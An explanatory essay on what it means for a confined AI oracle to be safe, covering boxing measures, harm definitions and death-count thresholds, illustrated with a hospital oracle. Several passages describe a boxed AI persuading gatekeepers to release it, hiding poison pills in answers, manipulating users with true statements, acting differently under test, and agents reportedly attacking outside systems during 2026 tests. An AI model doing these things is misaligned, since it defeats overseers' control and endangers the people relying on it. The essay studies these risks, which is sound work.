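# What makes a confined AI system safe: definitions beyond the absence of harm to humans

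## What is a confined AI system, and what is a definition of its safety for?

A confined AI system is a program that its builders have cut off from the rest of the world except for a narrow channel through which people enter inputs and read outputs. The barriers around it make up the box. They can be physical, like walls and missing network cables; software, like a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one); or procedural, like a rule that two people must read every output before it leaves the room. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats "AI boxing", "AI containment" and "AI confinement" as synonyms.

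The idea comes from discussions of AI systems that are at least as capable as people and whose goals nobody has been able to check. Babcock and colleagues reason that such a system, with almost any goal, would find it useful to keep running, gather resources and copy itself onto other computers. It would also have a motive to fool its testers. A box lets researchers study the system despite these risks. They propose it as a temporary tool, for use until developers can build systems that don't need one.

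An oracle is a confined AI system whose only intended action is to answer questions. The wiki entry *Oracle AI* on LessWrong, a web forum where much of this debate took place, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013) compares the oracle with two other imagined designs: the "genie", which tries to carry out its owner's wishes, and the "sovereign", which acts on its own goals. An oracle seems less dangerous than either because it only answers questions.

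Suppose a hospital's research group keeps an oracle in a locked room, on a computer with no network connection. A researcher types in a question asking what treatment would cure a particular form of pancreatic cancer. The system prints the structure of a molecule, a recipe for making it and a dosing schedule. Chemists make the compound and doctors give it to patients. The system only printed text. People carried out every physical step after that, and they did so because of what they had read.

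### The box and its channel

Armstrong lists many physical measures for confining an AI system. The builders could put the machine in a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), give it no moving parts, surround it with explosives that a willing gatekeeper can set off, and bury everything in a concrete bunker. He prefers simple precautions to complex ones because a system might hack an elaborate electronic lock but could not break down a wall without limbs.

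Other measures limit what the system can say or know. Its operators could allow it only three answers, "yes", "no" and "undetermined", or reset it after each run so that it doesn't carry a plan from one question to the next. Armstrong is less hopeful about restricting the information the system receives, because a very capable system could infer a great deal from any question, and its operators could not measure how much they had revealed.

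On the software side, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, want a container that blocks unintended channels (such as radio interference or the remains of deleted files), keeps the system from tampering with the logs its developers read, and returns the hardware to a clean state after each test. Existing products fell well short of this. Their 2017 paper reports that every major virtualization and sandboxing product they examined had had critical vulnerabilities discovered in the previous two years.

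Even a flawless container would leave an opening for questions to go in and answers to come out. As the LessWrong entry points out, this means an oracle is not causally isolated. In the hospital, the purpose of the exercise is to get the four printed pages, so a box that blocked them would stop the research.

### From leaking programs to oracles

Lampson (1973) described a version of this problem in computer security in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer runs somebody else's program, the "service", on private data. Even if the customer's computer blocks all unauthorized access, the service can still harm him in two ways, by not performing as advertised or by leaking his data to the service's owner. Lampson called preventing the leak the confinement problem.

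Some of the leaks he listed are hard to spot. A service could encode data in the bill it sends, or in how heavily it loads the machine, which another program could watch. He wrote that "total isolation", in which a confined program makes no calls on any other program, would be enough to prevent leaks but was "quite impractical".

Lampson wrote that confinement is "not an intrinsic property of a program but a constraint" that someone can impose on it when it runs. This applies directly to AI. The same program can be confined in one run and unconfined in the next, so one has to know the set-up to say whether it is confined.

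But Lampson was addressing a different threat. His rules protect the caller by stopping the service from transmitting information to anyone else, and they don't restrict what the program tells the caller. With an oracle, the caller is among the people at risk. A lethal cancer treatment would reach the hospital through the one path Lampson deliberately left open. It would be an example of an injury he set aside, a service that does not perform as advertised. He saw no general technical remedy for that short of certifying the program. He did note that a dissatisfied customer at least has the incorrect outputs as evidence for claiming compensation, but in the cancer case that evidence might be a patient's death.

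In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), the paper that did most to shape the discussion of oracles, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom again treated both harms as parts of one problem. They divided it into accuracy, which means getting correct answers out of the system, and containment, which means keeping the system in its box.

Armstrong built an argument on that split a year later. Suppose libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups each tried to build a safe autonomous AI. Each would have to write its own values into the machine, and they would disagree about the result. If they tried to build a safe oracle instead, he thinks they would all want an AI that "stayed confined in a box and answered questions accurately". He roughly gauges difficulty by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. Human values take a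 far longer description than his short formula for an oracle, so by this measure a safe general AI is many orders of magnitude harder to build than a safe oracle.

He warns against taking the comparison too literally, and his own paper gives a reason not to. A few pages later, he tries to define "staying in" and finds it hard. A programmer would have to spell out the difference between waste heat leaving the box, which is fine, and a laser that blasts the outside, which is not. The formula is short partly because it leaves readers to fill in such details.

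### Four claims that run together

When people say a machine like the hospital's is safe, they tend to mean one of four things: it stays contained, its goals are benign, its answers are accurate, or its use is safe. Any one of these can be true while another is false.

Even if a box leaks no signals and lets no code be copied out, the four pages still leave by the printer. Armstrong denies that a superintelligent AI is safe "merely because it is boxed", and he has two main dangers in mind. The first is that the AI could persuade someone to let it out. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in typed conversations with people who would earn $10 for keeping him in, and by Armstrong's account he persuaded them to release him in three of five games. Five games between humans are limited evidence about machines, but they suggest that the gatekeeper is a weak part of the box. The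 second danger is that the AI could supply useful technology containing "poison pills" that nobody can detect, which is the hospital's case.

Benign goals don't guarantee safety either, because a system that aims only to cure patients can still get the toxicology wrong. Some writers nonetheless treat goals as the central problem. The LessWrong entry presents the argument that an intelligent agent could change the world deeply even through a narrow channel, so an oracle with goals is safe only if those goals are fully compatible with human ones. On that view, a safe oracle is as hard to build as an unconfined friendly AI, and one might as well build the friendly AI.

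Armstrong partly agrees, conceding that writing a fully friendly goal for an oracle is not much simpler than writing one for a general AI. His case for oracles relies on accepting imperfect goals and surrounding them with a box and a set of checks. Much of the disagreement over whether safe oracles are easier to build therefore depends on which of the four claims each side has in mind.

An accurate answer can still be dangerous. Suppose the compound shrinks tumours as the four pages state, but also destroys the liver within five years. The researcher asked only about the tumour, so the answer can omit the liver damage and still be true in every sentence. Or suppose someone in the laboratory notices that an intermediate product in the recipe works as a poison. Armstrong acknowledges that owners could use an oracle for selfish or destructive ends and that its answers might be dangerous in themselves,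 but his formula for a safe oracle doesn't address these risks. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, expect most oracles to have an incentive to gain control over the world by manipulating users through the content of their answers. An oracle could manipulate users with carefully selected true statements.

Safe use is a claim about the machine, the question, the people who read the answer, and any trials done before patients are treated, all taken together. It can be true even when other claims about the system are false. An oracle that is poor at chemistry does little damage in a laboratory that tests every compound and throws out the bad ones, but it could kill patients in a clinic that injects them with a compound the same day the oracle proposes it.

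### What a safety criterion has to do

A safety criterion is a rule that classifies systems, together with the way people use them, as safe or unsafe. "It stays in the box and answers accurately" is one such rule. Somebody at the hospital needs the criterion to decide whether to switch the machine on, whether to ask it about cancer, and whether to act on the reply.

A definition of safety can fail by classifying a dangerous system as safe, as Armstrong's formula does with the treatment that ruins the liver. It can also fail by classifying only useless systems as safe, such as an oracle that is trivially safe because it returns a blank page.

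The second failure wastes money, and the containment literature suggests that it can also weaken security. In 2016 Babcock and colleagues considered limiting a system's output to a small number of multiple-choice questions. They judged that this would stop the system from talking its way out, but would also "severely hamper" its usefulness. The hospital could learn whether compound 14 looks better than compound 15, but it could not get a new molecule. A year later the same three researchers described a container that is usable only up to a point, where a frustrated researcher breaks something critical to security to get round a limitation. They considered this worse than an unusable container. If a safety criterion is too strict to work under, people will work outside it and it will not protect anyone.

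Defining "safe" is also a separate task from showing that a particular machine is safe. Engineers show this with a safety case, which *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes as a structured argument, backed by explicit evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a particular context. The practice began in the British nuclear industry more than sixty years ago. A definition of safety states the conclusion the argument must reach, and tests and inspections support that conclusion.

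A test for safety is easily mistaken for a definition of it. Armstrong proposes asking an oracle only questions that people could solve themselves given enough time, then choosing, say, a thousand of its answers at random after it has given them and checking each one thoroughly. This would give a good estimate of how often the system is right on questions of that kind, but the hospital would still not know whether being right is enough. The estimate also depends on keeping the selection secret, because a system that can work out which questions its operators will check may answer those differently. Babcock and colleagues expect this problem, since a system that knows it is being tested will probably try to pass, even if it lacks the property being tested.

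### How much the word should cover

Any safety criterion has to specify which harms count, and the field has no settled usage on this. Fearnley and Habli start from the dominant definition in safety engineering, especially in industry, which is that a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The definition covers harm to human health, property and the environment, and harm to health has mostly meant death, bodily injury and severe psychological damage. Which risks are acceptable varies by industry and application and requires a value judgement. The definition therefore allows some harm. For example, doctors accept that chemotherapy poisons patients because the tumour would harm them more.

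Fearnley and Habli argue that the word has since undergone "concept creep", a term the psychologist Nick Haslam coined in 2016 for the way harm-related concepts widen over time. "Bullying", for example, once meant intentional and repeated aggression among children against someone weaker, and now also covers adults in offices. Concepts creep vertically when they take in milder cases and horizontally when they take in new kinds of case. They say AI safety has crept vertically to include users' emotional wellbeing, and horizontally to include systemic injustice and existential risk.

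In the hospital's case, a compound that damages livers or pollutes a river counts against the oracle under the engineering definition. Under the wider definitions, a treatment that works poorly for an ethnic group missing from the medical records might also count against it, and so might patients' distress at taking a drug that no human designed.

Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the widening is progress, but they describe drawbacks on both sides. If everything is a safety issue, the word becomes too broad to guide any decision. The philosopher John Tasioulas made that complaint about the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit, which in his view stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". But the old engineering sense of the word may leave out real consequences of AI systems. Fearnley and Habli ask people to say openly which conception they are using.

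Fearnley and Habli treat existential risk, the worry that first led people to propose confining AI, as a late addition to the meaning of "safe". That seems wrong for human extinction, which is harm to health on any reading. It is easier to accept for other things they include under the term, such as the loss of human agency and of humanity's capacity to create value and meaning. Dependence on an oracle, for instance, could cause that loss without any injury that the older definition would count.

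## Why is "no human is harmed" not enough?

System safety engineering counts harm to people, assets and the natural environment, and Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that AI developers should do the same. The obvious safety criterion for the hospital's oracle, that it harms no human, covers only harm to people.

She criticizes AI researchers' habit of calling a system safe once it does what people want. Engineers call the things people want from a system its requirements, and a machine can meet all of them and still injure a bystander. In one of her examples, an automated car has to make a turn, and the requirement is that it gets into the appropriate lane. The safety rule is that it must not cross a lane boundary if that would make any other road user travelling at a legal speed accelerate, brake or corner at more than two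 metres per second squared. A car that cuts across traffic to make its turn meets the requirement but breaks the safety rule.

The argument also applies to the compound that shrinks tumours but ruins the liver, which was unsafe even though it met the researcher's request. With a harm-based criterion, the hospital also doesn't need to work out what goals the machine has.

Shortening the definition to "no human is harmed" leaves out harm to the environment and to assets. It also leaves unspecified the period covered, whose actions count, and what the outcome is compared with.

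### A clean record

"Has harmed no one" describes only an AI's past. It is true of an oracle that nobody has yet asked a question, and of one that has answered forty questions well but will answer the forty-first with a lethal recipe. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports on a US National Science Foundation workshop where researchers had no single concise definition of safety. Their suggestions ranged from "bad things do not happen" to counts such as miles driven without an accident. Such a count is evidence about safety, and sometimes the best available, but the car may next drive in conditions the count doesn't cover, such as ice.

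Engineers get round this by looking for hazards, which Khlaaf defines as conditions that can lead to harm. A cracked boiler is a hazard on the day before it bursts. Conversely, if one patient dies of an allergy that no test could have found, the hospital might still reasonably call the oracle safe. A claim of safety is therefore about what would happen over some range of conditions, and somebody has to state the range. Khlaaf borrows a term from self-driving cars for such a statement. An "operational design domain" describes the conditions in which a system is meant to behave properly. Engineers may clear a car for highways in good weather but not for city streets in a storm. She thinks general-purpose models have too many possible uses and no such description, which makes their risks intractable to evaluate. An oracle that takes any question has the same problem, but a hospital could test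 one whose domain was limited to proposing cancer drugs that go through full trials before any clinic uses them.

A mathematical result also gives reason to distrust a good record. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) studied systems that maximize a score computed only from the situation, the action and the outcome, as standard machine learning does. They proved that for any such score, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which the system can choose needlessly harmful actions, even if its developers retrain it afterwards. An action is needlessly harmful if another would have done at least as well on average with less expected harm. The proof needs only a modest assumption, roughly that people care about outcomes as well as about which action the system picks. It shows that such a change exists, but not how likely one is. Still, an oracle could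 pass many checks on one population of patients and then do avoidable harm in the next.

AI developers treated two incidents in 2026 as safety failures even though nobody was hurt. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes AI agents that had likely attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while being tested. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests. Neither company reported a bodily injury, yet both suspended some of their training for a time. If "no human is harmed" refers only to bodily harm, it gave them no reason to do so. Khlaaf's wording covers both cases, because other people's computers are assets and a system that reaches them from inside a test is a hazard.

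### Whose act is the harm?

An oracle only prints text, so people carry out every step that could hurt a patient. If only the last act in the chain counts as harming, every oracle meets the "no human is harmed" standard, however lethal its answers are.

Lawyers have the same difficulty. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) examined how US law on defamation, speech integral to criminal conduct, and wrongful death might apply to text from AI models. They found many obstacles to holding anyone liable, and they recommend neither blanket immunity nor broad liability. In an example similar to the hospital case, a model that helps drug designers find cancer therapies may also contain information about how chemicals affect people, and could give instructions for a new neurotoxin to someone who asked how to hurt a person. That user is an obvious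 culprit, whereas everyone at the hospital meant well.

*Acting with AI* (2026) raises the question of whether the one acting through an AI agent is the person who gave the instruction, the developer, or the system that chose how to carry it out. The paper builds on the common law of concerted action, under which a person can be liable for giving substantial assistance or encouragement to somebody else's breach of duty. On that model, helping is an act in its own right, even if another person finishes the job. But liability still depends on somebody having breached a duty. If the doctors followed every protocol and the patients died anyway, a court may find nobody liable, but the hospital would be wrong to conclude that the oracle is safe.

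A scheme for recording incidents does better here, because it sets blame aside. The coders for *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, first identify the system's act through which the harm came about. Then they note who stood between that act and the people it harmed, on a four-level scale from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries:

| Level | What it would look like with the oracle |
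|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | A patient reads the answer at home and takes the compound |
| Human on the loop | The oracle sends orders to an automated pharmacy while a pharmacist watches and can stop it |
| Human in the loop | A doctor approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| Human support | A chemist uses the program as a tool for work that remains her own |

The patient at home counts as out of the loop because the coding rules never treat the person harmed as the reviewer. Under these rules, printing an answer is an act, and the reader is one of the safeguards. That fits a criterion that judges the use along with the machine, but the reader may be a weak safeguard. Khlaaf, whose list of possible roles for a person in the loop includes "warm body", warns that adding one can be a way of shifting accountability, and that the risks stay hidden when nobody specifies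 what the person is there to do.

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) formally defines the harm a program can do through its reader, in this case an expert it helps to make a prediction. The program causes harm when the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with its help. The hospital could apply this test by asking whether its doctors would have treated the patient better without the four pages. It could never observe the answer directly, because no doctor treats the same patient both with and without the oracle. For this reason, the paper notes that nobody can determine this kind of harm from observational data without further assumptions.

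### Worse off than what?

That test is a case of the counterfactual comparative account, which Richens and colleagues describe as the most widely accepted definition of harm. On this account, an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. The baseline is what would have happened without the action.

To turn this into a formula, Richens and colleagues need three inputs. One is a causal model, meaning a set of equations for how each relevant fact depends on others and on chance. Another is a utility function, which gives a number for how well off the person is. The last is a default action, which fixes the baseline. In simplified notation, the harm of an action is

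*h* = E[ max(0, *U*(default) − *U*(actual)) ]

where E stands for the average over what might have happened under the default action, given what did happen. The "max" drops every case in which the person would have been no better off, so one patient's gain can't cancel another patient's loss.

Their main example has two treatments for a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Suppose the oracle could print either one, and that survival counts as 1 and death as 0. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. For 1,000 patients, with no treatment as the default action, the sums are:

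| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 500 | 800 | 800 |
| Deaths among those who would have lived untreated | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Survivors who would have died untreated | 0 | 300 | 400 |
| Expected harm | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Expected benefit | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Treatment 1 has no effect on 400 patients, half of whom die, as they would have without treatment. Treatment 2 kills 200. If its deaths are unrelated to who would have recovered untreated, half of those 200 would otherwise have lived. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both treatments, which equals the rise in survival from 500 to 800 out of 1,000. Richens and colleagues prove that this equality always holds. A hospital that looked only at survival rates could not distinguish the two treatments, although most doctors would strongly prefer the first.

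The paper proposes subtracting harm, multiplied by a chosen weight, from whatever the system maximizes. It tests this on a published model of how patients respond to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. A somewhat lower dose than the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. This is a useful result about reducing harm, but "no human is harmed" allows no harm at all. Treatment 2 fails that rule, as would a drug that saved 400 patients and killed one who would have lived. Hardly any effective medicine would pass, though the oracle that prints a blank page does. Deciding how many deaths a workable rule could tolerate requires a definition that counts them.

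### When doing nothing counts as harm

The blank page has a harm of zero only because the baseline is no treatment. If treatment 1 were already the standard of care and the hospital relied on the oracle to prescribe it, a blank page would cause 300 additional deaths per 1,000 patients, a harm of 0.3.

Philosophers call this the problem of omission. In the standard example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the plain counterfactual account implies that Batman harmed him, which almost nobody accepts. Richens and colleagues solve the case by making "no gift" the default action. If Robin had paid for the clubs in a shop and the clerk refused to hand them over, they would make "hand them over" the default, so the refusal would be a harm. Similarly, a doctor who withholds a treatment that the guidelines require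 harms the patient, but a passing stranger who doesn't provide it does not.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) reach similar verdicts using a default utility instead of a default action. An outcome can count as harm only if it leaves someone below this default level of well-being. For example, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and can expect them, but not in a place where nobody expects a tip. They offer no general method for choosing the level.

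Beckers and colleagues also describe a case much like an oracle's. A program reads brain scans more accurately overall than human readers do, but it sometimes overlooks an operable tumour, and a patient dies. The family compares his death with what would probably have happened if a human had read the scan. The hospital replies that using the program is the best available policy, and that the fair comparison is with other outcomes under that policy. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a dispute about the right default, which their definition can describe but not settle. This is awkward for a safety criterion, because the people who run the oracle would often choose the default.

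### When the harm would have happened anyway

The other standard problem is pre-emption. Suppose the hospital's oracle prints the recipe for a poison, somebody uses it, and ten people die. If it had printed nothing, another oracle would have given the same person the same recipe an hour later. The ten are no worse off than on the baseline, so the counterfactual account implies that the first oracle harmed nobody, and any developer with a reckless competitor could use this excuse.

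Beckers and colleagues block it by using a more refined notion of cause. To find out whether one event caused another, they allow some facts to stay as they actually were while they change the event. In fact the second oracle printed nothing. Hold that fixed, silence the first oracle as well, and ten people live. The first oracle's answer therefore caused the deaths. Their full definition of harm has two conditions, and a third for what they call strict harm:

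- The outcome leaves the person below the default utility.
- The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.
- For strict harm, the alternative would not in fact have left the person in an even worse state.

The drug that destroys the liver shows what the third condition is for. Suppose a patient's death from cancer this year has a utility of 0, death from liver failure in five years has 0.5, and a full recovery, the default, has 1. On the plain counterfactual account, with no treatment as the baseline, the oracle only benefited the patient, since she gained more than four years. By the definition of Beckers and colleagues, it harmed her, because her outcome of 0.5 is below the default and she would recover without the drug if we hold fixed the fact that the cancer did not kill her. If the oracle could only name this compound or stay silent, the harm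 was not strict, because silence would have been worse for her. If it could also have printed a version of the molecule that spares the liver, the harm was strict relative to that option.

Beckers and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence, injuring its passenger, to avoid a worse crash. The manufacturer's model includes two options, the fence or the worse crash. The passenger's model adds a third, alerting him and letting him steer. They disagree only about which options belong in the model, and there is no natural limit to the options for an oracle that can print any text.

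Richens and colleagues handle pre-emption by leaving certain causal routes out of the calculation. In cases like Alice robbing Bob a moment before Eve would have, they leave out routes that run through other agents' behaviour. They ignore the effect of Alice's theft on Eve, so the theft counts as harm. Applied strictly, this policy would clear an oracle of all harm, because its text affects patients only through what readers do. To avoid that, the modeller has to choose to keep the route through the doctor and drop the one through the rival oracle. This supports the objection by Beckers and colleagues that choosing routes gives the modeller too much freedom to get the result she wants.

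Richens and colleagues argue that Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's definition counts too many things as harm. In one counterexample, a soldier is drowning and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer tries, and another will fire if he doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier is shot. The definition allows us to hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter never fired, in which case a rescue would have succeeded. The officer therefore counts as having harmed a man he could not have saved. Another counterexample concerns *Quantifying Harm* (2022), in which Beckers, Chockler and Halpern extend their definition to amounts of harm. Under the extended definition, a treatment counts as harmful because some of the patients who die on it would have survived on a second treatment.

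### Whose model, and which comparison?

Both definitions also depend on the causal model being right. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to the AI system's own model of the world, which makes sense when the aim is to predict what the system will do. This definition would be a poor safety criterion by itself, because an oracle whose model left out the liver would calculate that its compound harms no one.

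An objection of a different kind comes from Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, who show that pairwise comparisons of harm can go round in a circle. They invent trial results for three ways of managing latent tuberculosis and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects):

| Option | Outcomes (rank) | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1); 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
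| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2); 1/2 are cured with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3); 1/6 are cured without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

At least half the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on nothing. A hospital that switched whenever a new treatment helped at least as many patients as it harmed would go from nothing to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, leaving most patients worse off than at the start. An oracle could lead the hospital there by proposing a series of changes that each pass this test.

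The circle arises because the rule counts how many patients are worse off, ignoring by how much, and because it resets the baseline to the current treatment each time. Scoring every treatment against one fixed baseline can't produce a circle. The formula of Richens and colleagues also accounts for the size of each loss, so the example is a weaker objection to it than to simple head-counting. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities without considering what would have happened to each patient. That avoids the circle, but it makes treatments 1 and 2 equal again. Head-counting is still in use. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a "harm rate" as the share of people who do worse under an action that is better on average.

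### Who counts: animals and people not yet born

All these formulas require a person whose utility can go up or down. "No human is harmed" restricts that role to humans, which leaves out many other candidates.

The one-line rule doesn't count the harm if the oracle's compound gets into a river and kills the fish. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that a being's claim to consideration rests on its capacity to suffer, and that species is no better a reason than race for discounting pain. The formulas can include animals, since one can assign a utility to a dog as easily as to a patient. An opposing view, going back to Kant, is that people owe duties only to rational beings and that cruelty to animals is wrong because of what it does to human character. A practical objection is that toxicologists might well discover the liver damage by testing the compound on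 animals, which a rule against harming any animal would forbid. This is a stronger objection to demanding zero harm than to counting animals. If two drugs cure equally well and one of them kills the fish, the criterion should be able to favor the other.

People not yet born raise a harder problem. A drug taken during pregnancy may injure a child who would otherwise have been healthy, and that child is worse off. But suppose the oracle designs a fertility drug that shifts the month in which couples conceive, and every child conceived on it has a heart defect. Without the drug, those couples would have conceived from a different egg and sperm and had other, healthy children, and the children with the defect would never have existed. If the lives of the children with the defect are worth living, none of them is worse off than on the baseline, so "no human is harmed" holds even though thousands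 of children grow up with damaged hearts. Derek Parfit named this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

One response is to drop the comparison. Richens and colleagues discuss a "non-comparative" account by the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, on which causing someone pain, disease, disability or death harms them, whatever the alternative would have been. The children with heart defects then count as harmed. Richens and colleagues object that this account misses other harms, since a thief who takes half of a lottery jackpot harms the winner even though the winner is still rich and not in a bad state. The account also seems to count too much as harm, because every life contains some pain, and on a strict reading anyone who has a child harms the child.

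Parfit responded that it makes no moral difference whether the worse-off children are the same people as the better-off ones. If the same number of people will live either way, the outcome with worse lives is worse. This seems the better repair for a safety criterion, because it explains what is wrong with the fertility drug without counting every birth as an injury. But it abandons the idea that safety is about harm to particular people, and it doesn't cover cases where the oracle's advice changes how many people will live.

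A definition of safety should cover foreseeable harm to future people, such as a defect in children who will be born next year, even though some would rather leave future people out altogether. Their objection is fair when applied to the strict rule of "no harm to anyone, ever", which is impossible to check because nobody can name future people and almost any large change in medicine affects who meets whom and so who is born.

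### Minds inside the box

The harms discussed so far all reach their victims through an answer that leaves the box. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a harm that happens inside it, which he called "mind crime". A very capable system might study people by simulating them, and a detailed enough simulation of a human mind might itself be conscious. The system could run vast numbers of these minds, subject them to the conditions it was studying, and delete them once it had its results.

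The hospital might ask the oracle how patients will bear the side effects. The oracle simulates ten thousand patients in detail, many of them in severe pain, and prints a one-page summary. The oracle has stayed confined, the summary is accurate, and nobody outside is worse off. But if the simulated patients felt anything, the worst harm in the project happened inside the box, and stronger confinement would only have made it harder to notice.

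Whether to count simulated minds depends on what one thinks a mind is. If consciousness depends only on the pattern of processing, and not on the material that carries it out, then a faithful simulation of a patient in pain is in pain. The concern grows with scale, because a computer can run many copies at high speed. John Searle argued the opposite in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He saw no more reason to expect a simulated mind to be real than to expect a simulated rainstorm to get anyone wet. Even people who reject Searle's view have no agreed test for which simulations would be conscious, so inspectors could not yet apply a criterion that protects simulated minds.

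The non-identity problem also arises here. The simulated patients would never have existed without the oracle's calculation, so on the counterfactual account their suffering counts as harm only if their short lives are worse than no life at all. It is also unclear whether a simulated patient who remembers a childhood and a diagnosis is a "human" under the rule. While these questions remain open, the hospital could take the simple precaution of having the oracle predict side effects from statistics on past patients where those are sufficient, and keeping detailed simulations of people out of the box.

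## Can safety be defined by counting deaths or survivors?

A rule that allows no harm rejects nearly every effective medicine, so a workable definition has to tolerate some deaths. A threshold definition does this by calling a system safe if a counted harm, or its probability, stays below a stated number. The researcher Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2022) gave the best-known one in *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* Under his definition, an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do) is safe if its deployment has at most a 50% chance of killing over a billion people.

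Soares took the figures from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who played the boxed AI in the conversations that Armstrong reports. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky (2022) wrote that he would accept odds slightly better than these if the AGI also carried out some enormous and useful piece of engineering.

By this standard, an oracle would count as safe even if its recipe killed every cancer patient in the world, because there are far fewer than a billion of them.

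### Why the bar is so low

Yudkowsky expects that the first dangerously powerful AGI will kill everyone unless somebody solves problems that nobody is on course to solve. In his essay *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he says that practically all of the difficulty is in getting the risk of that outcome below near-certainty. He thinks a team that managed this could reduce the risk to under 5% "with only slightly more effort".

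Soares compares the problem to finding a circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time. An engineer with such a circuit can run it about 13,500 times independently and take the majority answer, which will be right 99% of the time. Nobody can deploy an AGI 13,500 times and take the majority outcome, so the comparison only roughly illustrates where the difficulty lies.

Neither offers evidence that the later progress would be quick, and in aviation it was slow. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) puts the rate of fatal accidents at about one in 16 million flights, and reports that it took 50 years to cut deaths per distance travelled roughly a hundredfold. That is about 25 years for each tenfold reduction, the same size as the step from 50% to 5%. Aviation engineers could also learn from wreckage, whereas Yudkowsky himself stresses that nobody would get a second try after a failure with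 a dangerous AGI.

David Johnston, replying to Soares's post, asked whether the 50% is Soares's own estimate or that of someone who knows everything practical about the system. He also asked whether two such AGIs, deployed in parallel universes with minor random differences, would have only a 25% chance of both killing more than a billion people. If the danger comes from chance events during training, 25% is about right. But if the 50% reflects doubt about whether the design works, both would have the same outcome, and the answer is close to 50%. More testing could settle doubt about the design in advance, so it matters which kind of uncertainty the definition refers to.

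### The condition that the system be useful

The second half of Yudkowsky's definition, which people can easily leave out when quoting it, requires an AGI that can perform a "pivotal use", a task large enough to prevent anybody else from building an AGI that destroys the world. He includes it because a sponge is very safe too. His example of a pivotal use is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on. He doesn't advocate this, but gives it as a mild overestimate of the power required. Soares likewise says that people can already build AI systems that won't destroy the world, and that the hard part is making one that is both safe and relevant.

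This definition excludes the trivially safe oracle that prints a blank page. It also excludes the hospital's oracle, because curing pancreatic cancer doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AGI. The definition was meant for a much larger decision than whether to switch on a confined system.

The pivotal use also explains why someone might accept such odds. At the limit of Soares's definition, the expected number of deaths is at least 500 million. Yudkowsky thinks the alternative is worse, because he expects five other actors to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. If everyone would otherwise die, even a 50% chance of survival would save billions of lives on average.

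A commenter posting as aogara disputed that baseline in the replies to Soares's post. He expects governments and companies to stay well ahead of individuals and to contain weaker AGIs by denying them resources. He also described safety as an ongoing process with several layers, including monitoring and control over deployment. If he is right, the world could wait, and taking a 50% risk of catastrophe would be an avoidable choice. Soares seems to regard the bar as a sign that a team has solved most of the problem and could then drive the risk much lower, whereas Yudkowsky's "I'll take it" sounds more like permission to proceed.

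### The counts in symbols

Neither of them gives a formula, but we can reconstruct a family of definitions from their wording. Let *D* be the number of people the system kills over a stated period, and *L* the number of people alive at the end of it. Somebody has to choose the limits *N*, *p*, *m* and *S*.

| Rule | The system is safe if |
|---|---|
| Cap on deaths | *D* ≤ *N* in every possible outcome |
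| Limit on the chance of many deaths | P(*D* > *N*) ≤ *p* |
| Limit on expected deaths | E[*D*] ≤ *m* |
| Minimum number of survivors | *L* ≥ *S* in every possible outcome |
| Limit on excess deaths | *D* is replaced by *X* in any of the first three rules |

Here *X* is the number of deaths from all causes minus the number expected under the baseline. Using *X* avoids having to decide who caused each death, but it requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline is disputed. A rule that counts all deaths needs some subtraction because about 60 million people die every year. Without it, a cap of a billion deaths would be exceeded within 17 years even in a world with no AI.

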